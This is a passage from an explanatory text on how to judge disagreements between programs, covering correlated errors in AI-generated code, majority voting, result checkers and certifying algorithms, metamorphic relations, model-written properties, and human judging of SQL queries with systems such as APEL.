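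When compilers disagree on the output of a Csmith program, the majority is a good guide to which compiler is wrong. The program's checksum can take billions of values, so two compilers with different bugs are very unlikely to print the same wrong one. Yang and colleagues reported that they had never seen two unrelated compilers do so.

### Programs that fail together

Other programs are less independent, even if different people write them. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and had no contact with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. More than one version failed on 1,255 inputs,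 far more than they would have expected if the versions failed independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They had 23 models from five agent systems each write the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. On a million new inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

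Most of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that covers them. Versions in different languages and from different companies' models shared this error, and since the question has a yes-or-no answer, they also gave the same wrong answer.

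Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. A vote removes errors that only one version makes, but if two versions in a group share the circle mistake, the group will make it too.

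Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found similar limits when they tested twelve models, most of them small or no longer current, on 224 contest problems. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. This is a problem for judges because searches for distinguishing inputs tend to find edge cases.

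Two programs can fail on the same input but give different wrong answers, which may not mislead a vote. Multiple-choice tests measure more directly how often wrong answers match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used questions with three wrong options, so two models picking wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often than that, and one pair of closely related models agreed 97 percent of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so choosing better models for a vote does not make them more independent.

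The overlap was also large in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting was no way to find out which one.

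These figures make a third model's support much less convincing. Suppose C is wrong on half the questions that A gets wrong and B gets right, and repeats A's answer in 87 percent of those cases. Then c is about 0.44. Even if r is 0.8, the odds in A's favour are less than 2 to 1.

### Choosing among many programs

DiffCodeGen, a system by He and colleagues, chooses among 18 programs from one model. It spends a minute generating inputs, then measures the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. It uses these distances to sort the programs into two clusters and picks the most central program in the larger one.

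He et al. compared DiffCodeGen with other methods on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. One alternative has the model write tests and picks the program that passes most of them. Another, SkyCoder, has the model write inputs on which pairs of programs give different outputs, and picks the program whose outputs match the others' most often. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

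| Model | One attempt | Vote on model-written tests | SkyCoder | DiffCodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4 | 37.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44.8 | 50.8 | 46.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 47.4 | 45.5 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.9 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 54.4 |

DiffCodeGen did best with three of these four models. It was also much faster, taking 22 minutes with GPT-4o-mini, while SkyCoder took almost ten hours. The gain was smaller for GPT-5 nano, a stronger model, which went from 88.5 to 91.2 percent.

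The largest cluster is wrong when most of the programs share a mistake, and when the request is ambiguous it may reflect only one of several reasonable readings. He et al. acknowledge both problems. All 18 programs also come from one model, and Nogueira et al. found that voting helped least in that setup.

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) handles disagreements more cautiously. When two programs behave alike on all the existing tests, the system looks for an input that separates them and creates two tests from it, one expecting the first program's output and the other expecting the second's. It keeps both tests and estimates the probability that each is correct.

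The system also estimates each program's probability of being correct. Estimates for programs and tests start at 0.2, but the system treats the one to three worked examples in the problem statement as certainly correct. Passing an example multiplies a program's odds of being correct by 5, and failing one rules the program out. Credible programs then have more influence on the estimates for the other tests, and vice versa.

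Suppose A, B and C have each passed two examples, so each is at about 0.86. A and B differ on a new input, and C gives the same output as A. With Silva and Perera's settings and updates at full strength, the test based on A's output rises to 0.63 and the one based on B's falls to 0.03. Without C, both would be at about 0.19, because A and B have the same record. The two estimates need not add up to one, so both can stay low if neither output is right. However, the calculation counts C's result as separate evidence, so a mistake that A and C share will distort the estimates, just as it would distort a vote.

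On 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems, BACE solved 72.5 percent with the model GPT-OSS-120b, compared with 57.5 percent for a single direct attempt. AgentCoder, an earlier system that assumes its generated tests are correct, solved 52.1 percent. Treating the tests as uncertain evidently matters, but Silva and Perera did not run BACE without the paired tests, so it is unclear how much those tests contributed.

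### When the reference is wrong

Even a carefully prepared reference can be wrong. BIRD is a widely used benchmark for systems that translate everyday-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each question has a human-written reference query. To score a system, BIRD runs the system's query and the reference on one database and checks whether the results match.

Klopfenstein and colleagues replaced this check with a search for any small database on which the two queries differ. Their tool, SpotIt, turns the queries into logical constraints and uses a solver to look for such a database, first with one row per table and then with up to five. It runs both queries on any database it finds to confirm the difference. On BIRD's 1,533 questions, the measured accuracy of ten systems fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points.

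The systems' errors explain only part of that drop. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 differences for the system that had ranked first. The reference query was wrong in most of them, the system's query was wrong in 26 percent, and the question was ambiguous in 10 percent. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed BIRD's check but differed from the reference on one of SpotIt's databases. The reference was wrong in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

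One question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query was meant to exclude patients whose result is coded "-" or "+-", but it combines the two conditions incorrectly and excludes only "-". On BIRD's database, it returns the same date as a query that excludes both codes. The dates differ if the youngest patient's result is coded "+-", and someone who knows what the codes mean can then see which query is wrong without reading any SQL.

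When all ten systems disagreed with the reference, the reference was usually wrong. But all ten queries had already matched the reference on BIRD's own database, so they were probably close to correct. Ten systems that misunderstood a question in the same way would also disagree with a correct reference, so unanimous disagreement is a reason to check the reference but isn't enough to overrule it.

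*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) also describes widespread errors in a smaller version of BIRD and in Spider 2.0-Snow, another benchmark. For the audit, its authors replaced the smaller BIRD's databases with fuller versions, because a wrong query can look right on a database with few rows.

### When the reference is too narrow

A correct reference can also be misleading if other correct answers exist. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems reported in real Python projects, each with the patch the developers used to fix it. A generated patch counts as correct if it passes a selection of the project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compared 877 patches that had passed with the developers' own.

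The tool PatchDiff has a language model write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with both patches to filter out random results. It found differences for 260 of the 877 patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that running all of the developers' existing tests had missed 215 of those.

One of the researchers then examined 77 of the 260 by hand, using the problem report, the tests and both patches, and discussed unclear cases with a colleague. They judged 22 of the generated patches incorrect and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51. The share of incorrect patches in the sample is therefore between 29 percent, if all the undecided patches are correct, and 95 percent, if none are. Wang and colleagues counted only the definite errors when they estimated that the benchmark overstated the tools' success rates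 by about 6 percentage points.

Some of the 22 were easy to judge once a test had exposed the difference. In one, SymPy, a mathematics library, was rejecting ordinary points in one of its modes because it wrongly detected imaginary coordinates. The generated patch turned off the check in that mode. PatchDiff then tried a point that did have an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version rejected it, and the generated one accepted it. SymPy was always supposed to reject such points and nobody had asked for that to change, so the generated patch was wrong.

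Most of the undecided cases depended on details that the report did not specify. For example, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when users tried to save certain figures. Both patches fixed the crash, but only the developers' patch kept a reloaded figure linked to the object that draws it. The report did not specify whether that link should survive, so the developers' patch shows one acceptable behaviour but not whether the other is also acceptable. Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference only because the developers had also made an unrelated change.

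Some newer work tries to remove such details from the tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) uses a language model to find and exclude tasks whose official tests depend on one implementation. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds stricter tests to SWE-bench but avoids checking behaviour specific to the developers' patch, so that a different correct patch can still pass.

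## Settling the instance by checking a property of the outputs

A judge doesn't need a reference answer if the specification states the properties a correct output must have. A *result check* tests whether one output is correct for its input, without assuming that the program that produced it is correct. If the check covers the whole specification, it accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one. *CodeContests+* (2025) explains that programming contest problems with several correct outputs need a *checker*, a program that examines the output itself.

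### Checking a matrix product

Some results take much less work to check than to compute. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, finds the entry in row i and column j of the product by multiplying row i of A and column j of B entry by entry and adding up the results. Each of the n² entries takes n multiplications, so the whole product takes n³.

Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a faster way to check a proposed product C. The judge picks a list r of n random zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. Computing Br, A(Br) and Cr takes three multiplications of a matrix by a single column, or about 3n² multiplications of numbers. The two results always match if C is correct, and they match with probability at most 1/2 if C is wrong.

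To see why, suppose that D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is d·r_j plus terms that don't depend on r_j. Changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes this sum by d, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values. The error therefore shows with probability at least 1/2, whatever the other random choices are.

Suppose two programs multiply A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). One outputs the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and the other outputs 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50). Multiplying the first output by r also gives (22, 50), but multiplying the second by r gives (22, 51), so the second is wrong. With r = (1, 0), both outputs would have given (19, 43), and the test would have missed the error.

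Twenty independent tests reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to less than one in a million, and they never reject a correct one. For n = 1,000, the tests take about 60 million multiplications, while the schoolbook method takes a billion.

With two outputs to compare, the judge can do even less work by computing only one entry where the matrices differ. In the example, that entry is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. For n = 1,000, this takes 1,000 multiplications and proves that at least one of the matrices is wrong. The other matrix could still have an error elsewhere, which Freivalds' test would probably find.

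### Answers that come with a witness

For many problems, nobody knows a quick check that uses only the input and the output. The program may still be able to supply a *witness*, extra data that makes the output easy to check. An algorithm that supplies a witness with every answer is a *certifying algorithm*.

*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes how a bug led to the wide use of these algorithms in LEDA, a software library. In 1991 LEDA gained a program that decides whether a graph, a set of points joined by lines, can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent the developers a graph that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. Finding the bug took days, but the drawing showed immediately that the program was wrong. The developers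 then changed the program to output evidence for either answer. With "possible" it outputs a drawing, and with "impossible" it outputs a part of the graph that cannot be drawn without a crossing.

Suppose an organiser wants to divide six people between two tables so that no two people who dislike each other share a table. The pairs who dislike each other are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–1 and 3–6. One program outputs "possible" and another outputs "impossible".

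A seating plan is a witness for "possible", and a closed chain with an odd number of people, each of whom dislikes the next, is a witness for "impossible". Suppose the second program outputs the chain 1–2–3–4–5–1. The judge checks that all five pairs are on the list. If person 1 sits on the left, 2 must sit on the right, 3 on the left, 4 on the right and 5 on the left. But 5 and 1 dislike each other, so no seating plan works and the first program is wrong.

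Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* gives a method that always finds one witness or the other. The method seats person 1, then keeps adding someone who dislikes a person already seated, always at the opposite table from that person. Using the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 1–5 and 3–6 puts 1 and 3 on the left and everyone else on the right. The next step is to check the remaining pairs. 4 and 5 dislike each other but are both on the right. The links from 4 back to 5 run through 3, 2 and 1, so adding the pair 4–5 closes the odd chain. If there had been no clash, the seating plan would have been the witness. The judge doesn't have to know the method, or even that one of the two witnesses always exists.

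An invalid witness proves less than a valid one. Namjoshi and Zuck point out in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* that the program may have made its mistake in the answer or only in the witness. The judge should therefore treat the answer as unsupported, not as wrong.

The checker can have bugs too. LEDA has a checker for programs that pair up as many people as possible, and Alkassar and colleagues noticed that a published version of it did not test whether anyone appeared in two pairs. They then used a computer to help prove a checker for this problem correct, which was feasible because checkers are much shorter than the programs they check.

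### Refuting an answer with a better one

Suppose two solutions must pay 6 with as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. If one outputs 4 + 1 + 1 and the other outputs 3 + 3, the judge can reject the first because the second is also valid and uses fewer coins. The judge can do this without proving that two coins is the minimum.

The same reasoning works for any problem that asks for the cheapest, shortest or largest solution. Suppose two programs each plan a delivery route through the same 60 stops, one 412 kilometres long and the other 405. The judge checks that both routes visit every stop and adds up the distances. Proving that no route is shorter than 405 kilometres could take a very long computation, but the judge doesn't need that proof to reject the 412-kilometre route.

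Checking that both outputs are valid should come first, because an invalid output may look better than any valid one. Mehlhorn gives the example of Mathematica 4.2, an old version of a mathematics program, which returned 2 as the smallest number x satisfying both x = 1 and x = 2. This output fails the first condition. If another program had output "no solution", subtracting the first equation from the second would give 0 = 1, a witness that no solution exists.

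If the coin programs output only the numbers 3 and 2, the judge should ask for the two coins behind the lower answer. If they make a valid payment, they refute the 3. A valid payment with three coins would not settle the disagreement, because two coins might still be enough.

Even when a program outputs only the number of coins, the judge can often recover the coins themselves by running it on smaller amounts. Removing a 1, 3 or 4 from 6 leaves 5, 3 or 2, for which a correct program outputs 2, 1 and 2. Only the amount 3 needs one coin fewer than 6, so the payment must include a 3. Repeating the step for the remaining 3 gives the second coin.

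### Disputes over yes and no

Many yes-or-no problems have a witness for "yes" that is easy to check. In the satisfiability problem, the input is a logical formula, and the question is whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. If A outputs "yes" and B outputs "no", a choice that makes the formula true proves B wrong.

A may output "yes" without giving the choice. The judge can then extract it by fixing one variable at a time and running A on what remains. Take the formula

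(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

1. Set x to true. This leaves "z and (not y or not z)". A outputs "yes", so keep x true.
2. Set y to true. This leaves "z and not z", and A outputs "no". Set y to false instead, which leaves "z". A outputs "yes", so keep y false.
3. Set z to true, since that is all the formula still requires.
4. Put the three values into the original formula. All three parts are true, so B's "no" was wrong.

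A formula with 100 variables takes at most 200 runs, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. The judge doesn't have to trust A, because the last step checks the result directly.

The extraction can fail in two ways, and both show that A is wrong on at least one input. A may output "yes" for a formula but "no" for both of the formulas that result from fixing the next variable. These three outputs contradict each other, because any assignment that makes the formula true sets that variable to either true or false. Or A may keep outputting "yes" until every variable has a value, but those values make the formula false.

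A's error may be on an input other than the disputed one. If A had wrongly output "no" for the formula "z" in step 2, the extraction would have failed even though A's original "yes" was correct. A failure therefore proves that A is wrong on some input, but not that B is right on the disputed one. B's answer follows only if one of the two programs is guaranteed to be right on every input.

B can support its "no" with a proof that no choice works. Namjoshi and Zuck note that many satisfiability programs produce such proofs in a standard format, and a checker can go through them step by step. But the proof may be long. For some problems without known short witnesses, judges can use Blum and Kannan's program checkers, which test a program by running it on related inputs.

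### Properties that catch only some errors

When a complete check takes too much computation, the judge can use a *partial property*, a condition that every correct output meets but some wrong ones meet too. When sorting a list, for example, the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. Mehlhorn notes that the order is easy to check in a single pass, but checking for the same items is as hard as sorting. Namjoshi and Zuck avoid this difficulty with a witness that records where each item stood in the original list. Without a witness, a judge might check only the order. A program that loses items would then pass, as Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*.

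Suppose the input is 3, 1, 3, 2 and the judge checks whether each output is in increasing order, allowing repeats.

| Result | Example | What the judge can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One output fails | 1, 3, 2, 3 against 1, 2, 3, 3 | The first output is wrong. The second may be right or wrong. |
| Both fail | 1, 3, 2, 3 against 3, 2, 1 | Both outputs are wrong. |
| Both pass | 1, 2, 3 against 1, 2, 3, 3 | Nothing yet. Another property is needed. |

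In the last case, counting the items is enough to reject 1, 2, 3. If the wrong output had been 1, 2, 2, 3, the judge could have added up the items instead, since the total is 8 and should be 9. An output of 1, 1, 3, 4 would pass all three tests.

When one output fails the check and the other passes, a stronger property gives more reason to trust the output that passed. Suppose that, before the test, A and B each have a 45 percent chance of being right, and there is a 10 percent chance that both are wrong. If the property catches 80 percent of wrong outputs, and B fails while A passes, the probability that A is right rises to 96 percent. If it catches only 20 percent, the probability rises to 85 percent. B is certainly wrong in both cases, but a weak property is more likely to have missed an error in A.

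Good partial properties often come from the documentation. Naziri and colleagues describe an error in cronnext, a program that lists when a scheduled job will run. According to the manual, one setting runs a job every second day starting on Sunday, which means Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, but cronnext also listed a run at midnight on Monday. A judge who has read the manual can reject that output without working out the full list of times.

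### Comparing outputs on related inputs

If no property of a single output helps, the judge can run each program on a second input and check its two outputs against a *metamorphic relation*. Such a relation states how correct outputs must be related when their inputs are related in a certain way.

Let f(a) be the fewest coins that pay the amount a. For any coin worth c,

f(a + c) ≤ f(a) + 1,

because adding that coin to the best payment for a gives a payment for a + c. To settle the dispute over 6, the judge also runs both programs on 3. Each pays it with one coin, so 6 should take no more than two. The greedy program uses three and breaks the relation. The threes-first program uses two and satisfies it.

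The check exposes the greedy program only if the judge chooses a suitable second input. If the judge had chosen 5, the greedy program would have paid 4 + 1 and the threes-first program 3 + 1 + 1. The relation would then have allowed the greedy program three coins for 6 and the threes-first program four, so both would have passed. Choosing 2 doesn't expose the greedy program either.

A broken relation proves that the program is wrong on at least one of the two inputs, which may not be the disputed one. Suppose a program that outputs only numbers gives 1 for the amount 9 and 3 for the amount 10. The relation fails, but 3 is correct for 10, so the mistake is at 9. In the dispute over 6, the mistake must be at 6, because a single 3 is clearly a valid payment of 3.

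Relations can also connect two parts of a program. For example, encrypting a text and then decrypting it with the same key should return the original. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MR-Coupler*, show how checking this relation exposes an encryption routine that ignores the user's key and always uses a default one. The check misses the error if the tester happens to choose the default key. It would also miss the error if the decryption routine ignored the key in the same way, because the text would always come back intact.

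The relation for coins has a one-line proof, but many relations do not. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes optimisation as a rare field where mathematics supplies any number of provably valid relations. In other fields, people guess relations or collect them from existing material, and some turn out to be false.

Relations for language tasks are especially unreliable. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examined 967 cases where a language model had broken a relation and found that only 62 percent were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. Others arose because a question had several right answers. David Bowie, for example, is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a model that describes him first as one and then as the other has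 made no mistake.

### Model-written properties

Language models can now write properties and relations from a program's code or documentation, which saves a lot of work, but a false property can make a judge reject the correct solution. For the coin problem, a model might propose that the best payment always includes the largest coin that fits. A judge using this property would reject 3 + 3 and accept 4 + 1 + 1, even though the property seems plausible to anyone used to real money.

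Several recent experiments show how common false alarms are. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) had an AI agent read Python code, write properties, test them and report the failures that looked like bugs. The agent produced 984 reports. People reviewed some of them and found that 56 percent of those described real bugs. Naziri and colleagues tried the same tool with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs, including compilers and databases. They sampled 30 of the failures in its finished tests and found that 21 were false alarms. For a simpler tool that never runs its own tests, 26 of 30 were false alarms.

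Xu and colleagues had better results with relations between pairs of Java routines. When they asked four models for relations, between 11 and 21 percent of the working tests raised false alarms. Their system, which shows the model two related routines and filters the results, reduced this to between 5.5 and 14 percent. For example, the filter caught a false relation under which encrypting a text with the standard alphabet should give the same result as encrypting it with any other alphabet. Two people checked 100 of the system's tests and found 8 incorrect.

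The filter puts small deliberate errors in a copy of the program and runs each test on both versions. A sound test should pass at least as often on the original as on the damaged copy. The test for the false alphabet relation passed less often on the original than on a copy that ignored the chosen alphabet, where it passed every time. Without the filter, the best model's false alarm rate would have been 9.4 percent instead of 5.5 percent.

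These percentages measure different things. A mature program has few errors, so true properties rarely fail on it, and false properties can cause most of the failures even if few properties are false. In a disputed instance, at least one output is usually wrong, so a true property is more likely to fail. Suppose a judge has 100 disputes with one right output each, and a model writes one property for each dispute. Ninety of the properties are true and reject the wrong output 40 percent of the time, which gives 36 correct verdicts. Of the ten false properties, five reject only the right output. Then 5 of the 41 verdicts, or 12 percent, are wrong. If the true properties reject the wrong output only 10 percent of the time, there are 9 correct verdicts and still 5 wrong ones, so 36 percent are wrong.

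Weak properties are therefore a problem even when they are true, and models write many of them. For *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) asked five models to write conditions that the results of 420 real Python and Java routines should meet. They tested the conditions on the original routines and on about two dozen faulty versions of each. GPT-5 did best, but its conditions accepted the original and rejected every faulty version for at most 17 percent of the Python routines and 43 percent of the Java ones. This standard is strict, and a judge that had to catch only one wrong output would do better.

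An example from *VerusEval* (2026) shows how a property can omit an essential requirement. The task was to return the shortest list in a collection. The model's specification required the output to have the right length but did not require it to be in the collection. If the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], the specification accepts [9].

Tests with only correct outputs don't reveal this kind of gap. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), 77 percent of the specifications written by GPT-5.3-Codex accepted all the correct outputs. Adding wrong outputs to the test reduced the share that passed to 58 percent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the drop was only from 82 to 78 percent. Having a model read the specifications was no substitute for these tests, because GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications it had written.

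A model can also copy a program's mistake into the property. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models incorrect programs along with the requirements. In two groups of programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 and 21 specifications that followed the program's error, compared with 12 and 13 that were merely too weak. In a dispute, such a property would favour whichever program the model had read. It is safer to have the model write the property from the specification before it sees either program or its output.

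Complete checkers are also difficult for models to write. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest*, had a model write checkers for 700 contest problems that needed one. Only 334 worked on more than 95 percent of the test cases. A model then reviewed and corrected the checkers, which raised the number to 426 but still left 39 percent unusable.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for such faults by attacking each checker with wrong outputs that resemble right ones and correct outputs that differ from the standard answer. To avoid adding new mistakes, it keeps the inputs small, makes the model explain each answer and has another model check it. In fewer than 5 percent of cases, a human expert had to write or repair the tools, sometimes because checking an output was a hard problem, such as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure.

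A judge can test a property in much the same way. For example, an exhaustive search finds the fewest coins for every amount up to 10, and comparing the rule about the largest coin with those answers shows that the rule fails at 6. The judge can also check which sentence of the specification supports the property. If both outputs fail, the property itself may be wrong.

Correcting a false property is often easy. *PropGen* (2026) reports 127 model-written properties of mobile apps that raised false alarms, and the system repaired 118 of them. In 53 cases the repair changed the conditions under which the property applied, and in 64 it changed the result the property required.

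But when a property tests something the specification leaves open, repairing the property cannot settle what it should require. Naziri and colleagues counted failures of such properties as false alarms. A judge who encounters one has to ask someone who knows what the program is for.

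## Settling the instance by asking a person

A person can often settle a disputed instance without understanding either solution, as a shopkeeper can with the two payments for 6. This works if the input is small, the outputs are easy to read and the person knows what the specification means.

People can also answer questions that no reference program or result check can. Suppose a football coach asks for the name of the youngest player, and two players share the lowest age. One program lists both and another lists only one. The request is ambiguous, so someone has to ask the coach, whose answer adds to the specification. The shopkeeper who judges the two payments, however, is only applying an existing specification and can be wrong.

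### Choosing between database queries

Zhong, Snell and colleagues showed in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) that people who know no SQL can choose between SQL queries by judging their outputs. In one of their examples, the task is to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One query lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then keeps the names on both lists. Another finds the students who own both animals, then outputs their first names. Even an expert reading the SQL could miss the difference.

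In a database with two students, Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The name-matching query outputs "Alice", and the student-matching query outputs nothing. Neither student owns both animals, so anyone who understands the task can reject the first output.

The system, called APEL, finds such databases automatically and works as follows.

1. A language model writes many queries for the question. APEL groups those that return the same results on 1,000 random databases and keeps the 16 most frequent groups. Each group's share of the queries becomes its starting probability of being correct.
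2. APEL searches for a small database on which the likely candidates return different outputs.
3. A person sees the question, the database and up to six of the outputs in random order, and picks one of them or "none of the above".
4. APEL updates the probabilities. It stops when one candidate is above 90 percent or after three questions to the same person.

The update follows Bayes' theorem. Let p(s) be the current probability that query s is correct, s(i) its output on database i, and r the person's answer. The new probability is

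p(s | r) = p(s) · p(r | s(i)) / Σ p(s′) · p(r | s′(i)),

where the sum runs over all the candidates s′. The term p(r | s(i)) is the probability that the person answers r if s(i) is the correct output. Zhong and colleagues began by assuming that people answer correctly 70 percent of the time and otherwise pick an option at random.

Suppose the name-matching query starts with a probability of 60 percent and the student-matching query with 40. The person has three options: "Alice", "no names", and "none of the above". Under the assumption, the person picks the correct option with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.1. If the person picks "no names", the name-matching query gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the student-matching query 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The student-matching query's probability rises to 0.32/0.38, or 84 percent. A second answer in its favour would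 bring it to 98 percent. No single answer rules out a candidate, so later answers can still correct a careless mistake.

### Finding a small database that separates the candidates

APEL measures how much a database is likely to help by its expected information gain. The uncertainty about which query is correct is the entropy

H(p) = −Σ p(s) · log₂ p(s),

which is one bit for two equally likely candidates and zero when one is certain. The expected gain from showing database i is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

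IG(i) = H(p) − Σ p(r) · H(p after answer r).

The second sum runs over the possible answers, and p(r) is the probability of each answer given the current beliefs. In the example, the entropy starts at 0.97 bits, and the database with two Alices is expected to reduce it by 0.43 bits. A database with a single Alice who owns both animals would not reduce it, because both queries would output her name.

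Large databases tend to separate more candidates, but people can't work through them. APEL therefore generates many large random databases, picks the most informative one and repeatedly deletes 5 percent of its records at random. If a deletion makes the database less informative, APEL tries up to 20 other deletions before accepting a less informative database. It considers only databases with at most 30 records, prefers 15 or fewer, and removes tables and columns that no candidate uses.

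Small databases can be confusing in other ways. Random values might place the United States in Asia, and a question about the oldest person looks like a trick if the table contains only one person. APEL copies values from a real database and prefers examples in which each part of a query affects the result. It also avoids repeated values in columns where the real database has none. But a ban on repeated first names would rule out the two Alices and hide the error, so APEL drops such restrictions when it can't otherwise find an informative database.

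Zhong and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated person who always picked the output of the correct query. The questions came from Spider, a collection of everyday-language questions with SQL queries written by experts, and the candidate queries came from Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex's most likely query was correct for 72 percent of the questions. APEL raised this to 91 percent by asking the simulated person to choose an average of 1.8 times per question. Little further improvement was possible, because the 16 candidates included the correct query for only 94 percent of the questions.

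In the simulation, one answer about Spider's own databases raised accuracy to 86 percent, compared with 81 percent for one answer about a small database. But Spider's databases had 33,295 records on average, too many for a person to check. Asking about up to three small databases, with about 10 records between them, gave better results than asking about one huge one.

### What the students got right and wrong

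For the human study, Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL and were not studying computer science. The students watched a 12-minute video and then worked on 240 of the Spider questions. On average, two or three students worked on each question, and the databases they saw had about eight records.

Two of the researchers had already answered APEL's questions for the same 240 cases, and they used their answers to check Spider. They corrected 61 of the experts' queries, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. For example, one of the experts' queries was supposed to list every singer with the number of concerts they had given, but it left out singers who had given none. The table shows the percentage of queries that were correct by the corrected standard.

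| Difficulty | Codex alone | Students using APEL | Original experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78 | 83 | 93 |
| Medium | 65 | 80 | 78 |
| Hard | 43 | 73 | 63 |
| Extra hard | 36 | 47 | 50 |
| All | 59 | 75 | 75 |

The students matched the experts overall and did better on the hard questions. For the hardest group of questions, the candidates included the correct query only 69 percent of the time, so part of the shortfall was due to the model.

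The comparison with the experts needs care. The experts wrote their queries without a list of candidates, and according to Zhong and colleagues they preferred short, plausible queries because the models of the time were weak. The new standard also came from APEL's own questions, so errors those questions didn't expose may still count as correct. Codex is also long out of date, and a current model would get more of the queries right without help, leaving less for people to correct.

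Individually, the students chose the correct option only 72 percent of the time. With one randomly chosen student answering each question, 67 percent of the queries would have been correct. Zhong and colleagues reached 75 percent by combining the students' answers and estimating how reliable each student was and how difficult each database was. They made these estimates without the correct answers, by giving more weight to students who tended to agree with the others and with Codex. If most people misread a question in the same way, the shared misreading will raise their estimated reliability.

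Some mistakes came from reading too quickly. The training video warned that people often overlooked the word "no" in a question about battles in which no ships were lost in the English Channel. Other mistakes came from arithmetic, such as averaging eight nine-digit numbers. APEL measures difficulty only by the number of records, so it counts a short table as easy even when long numbers make the arithmetic hard.

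In other cases the question was ambiguous. "Houses or apartments with more than 1 room" could include one-room houses or exclude them. Asking more students about a phrase like this shows which reading is more popular, but only the person who wrote the question knows which one they meant. APEL also produced some impossible databases, in which people's ages didn't match their birthdays. Sorting by age and sorting by birthday then gave different outputs, though they would have given the same output on real data.

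Reliability matters a great deal when choosing what to show people. Suppose two solutions are equally likely to be right, exactly one is, and a person picks its output with probability q. The answer is then expected to remove

1 + q · log₂ q + (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

bits of uncertainty. That is 0.71 bits if q is 95 percent but only 0.14 if q is 72 percent. One answer about an easy input can therefore be worth five or more answers about a confusing one, even if people's mistakes are independent.

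### Confirming an output or supplying one

APEL's students picked from a list of outputs. A person can also confirm or reject a single proposed output, or see only the input and supply the output. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues compared the last two kinds of question in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), using TiCoder, a system first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022).

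TiCoder has a language model write several programs and several tests for a request. It then shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail, so that either answer removes many of them. For example, suppose the request is for a function that recognises lowercase words joined with an underscore. Some programs accept "aa_bb_cc" and others accept only two words. The user settles this by saying whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc".

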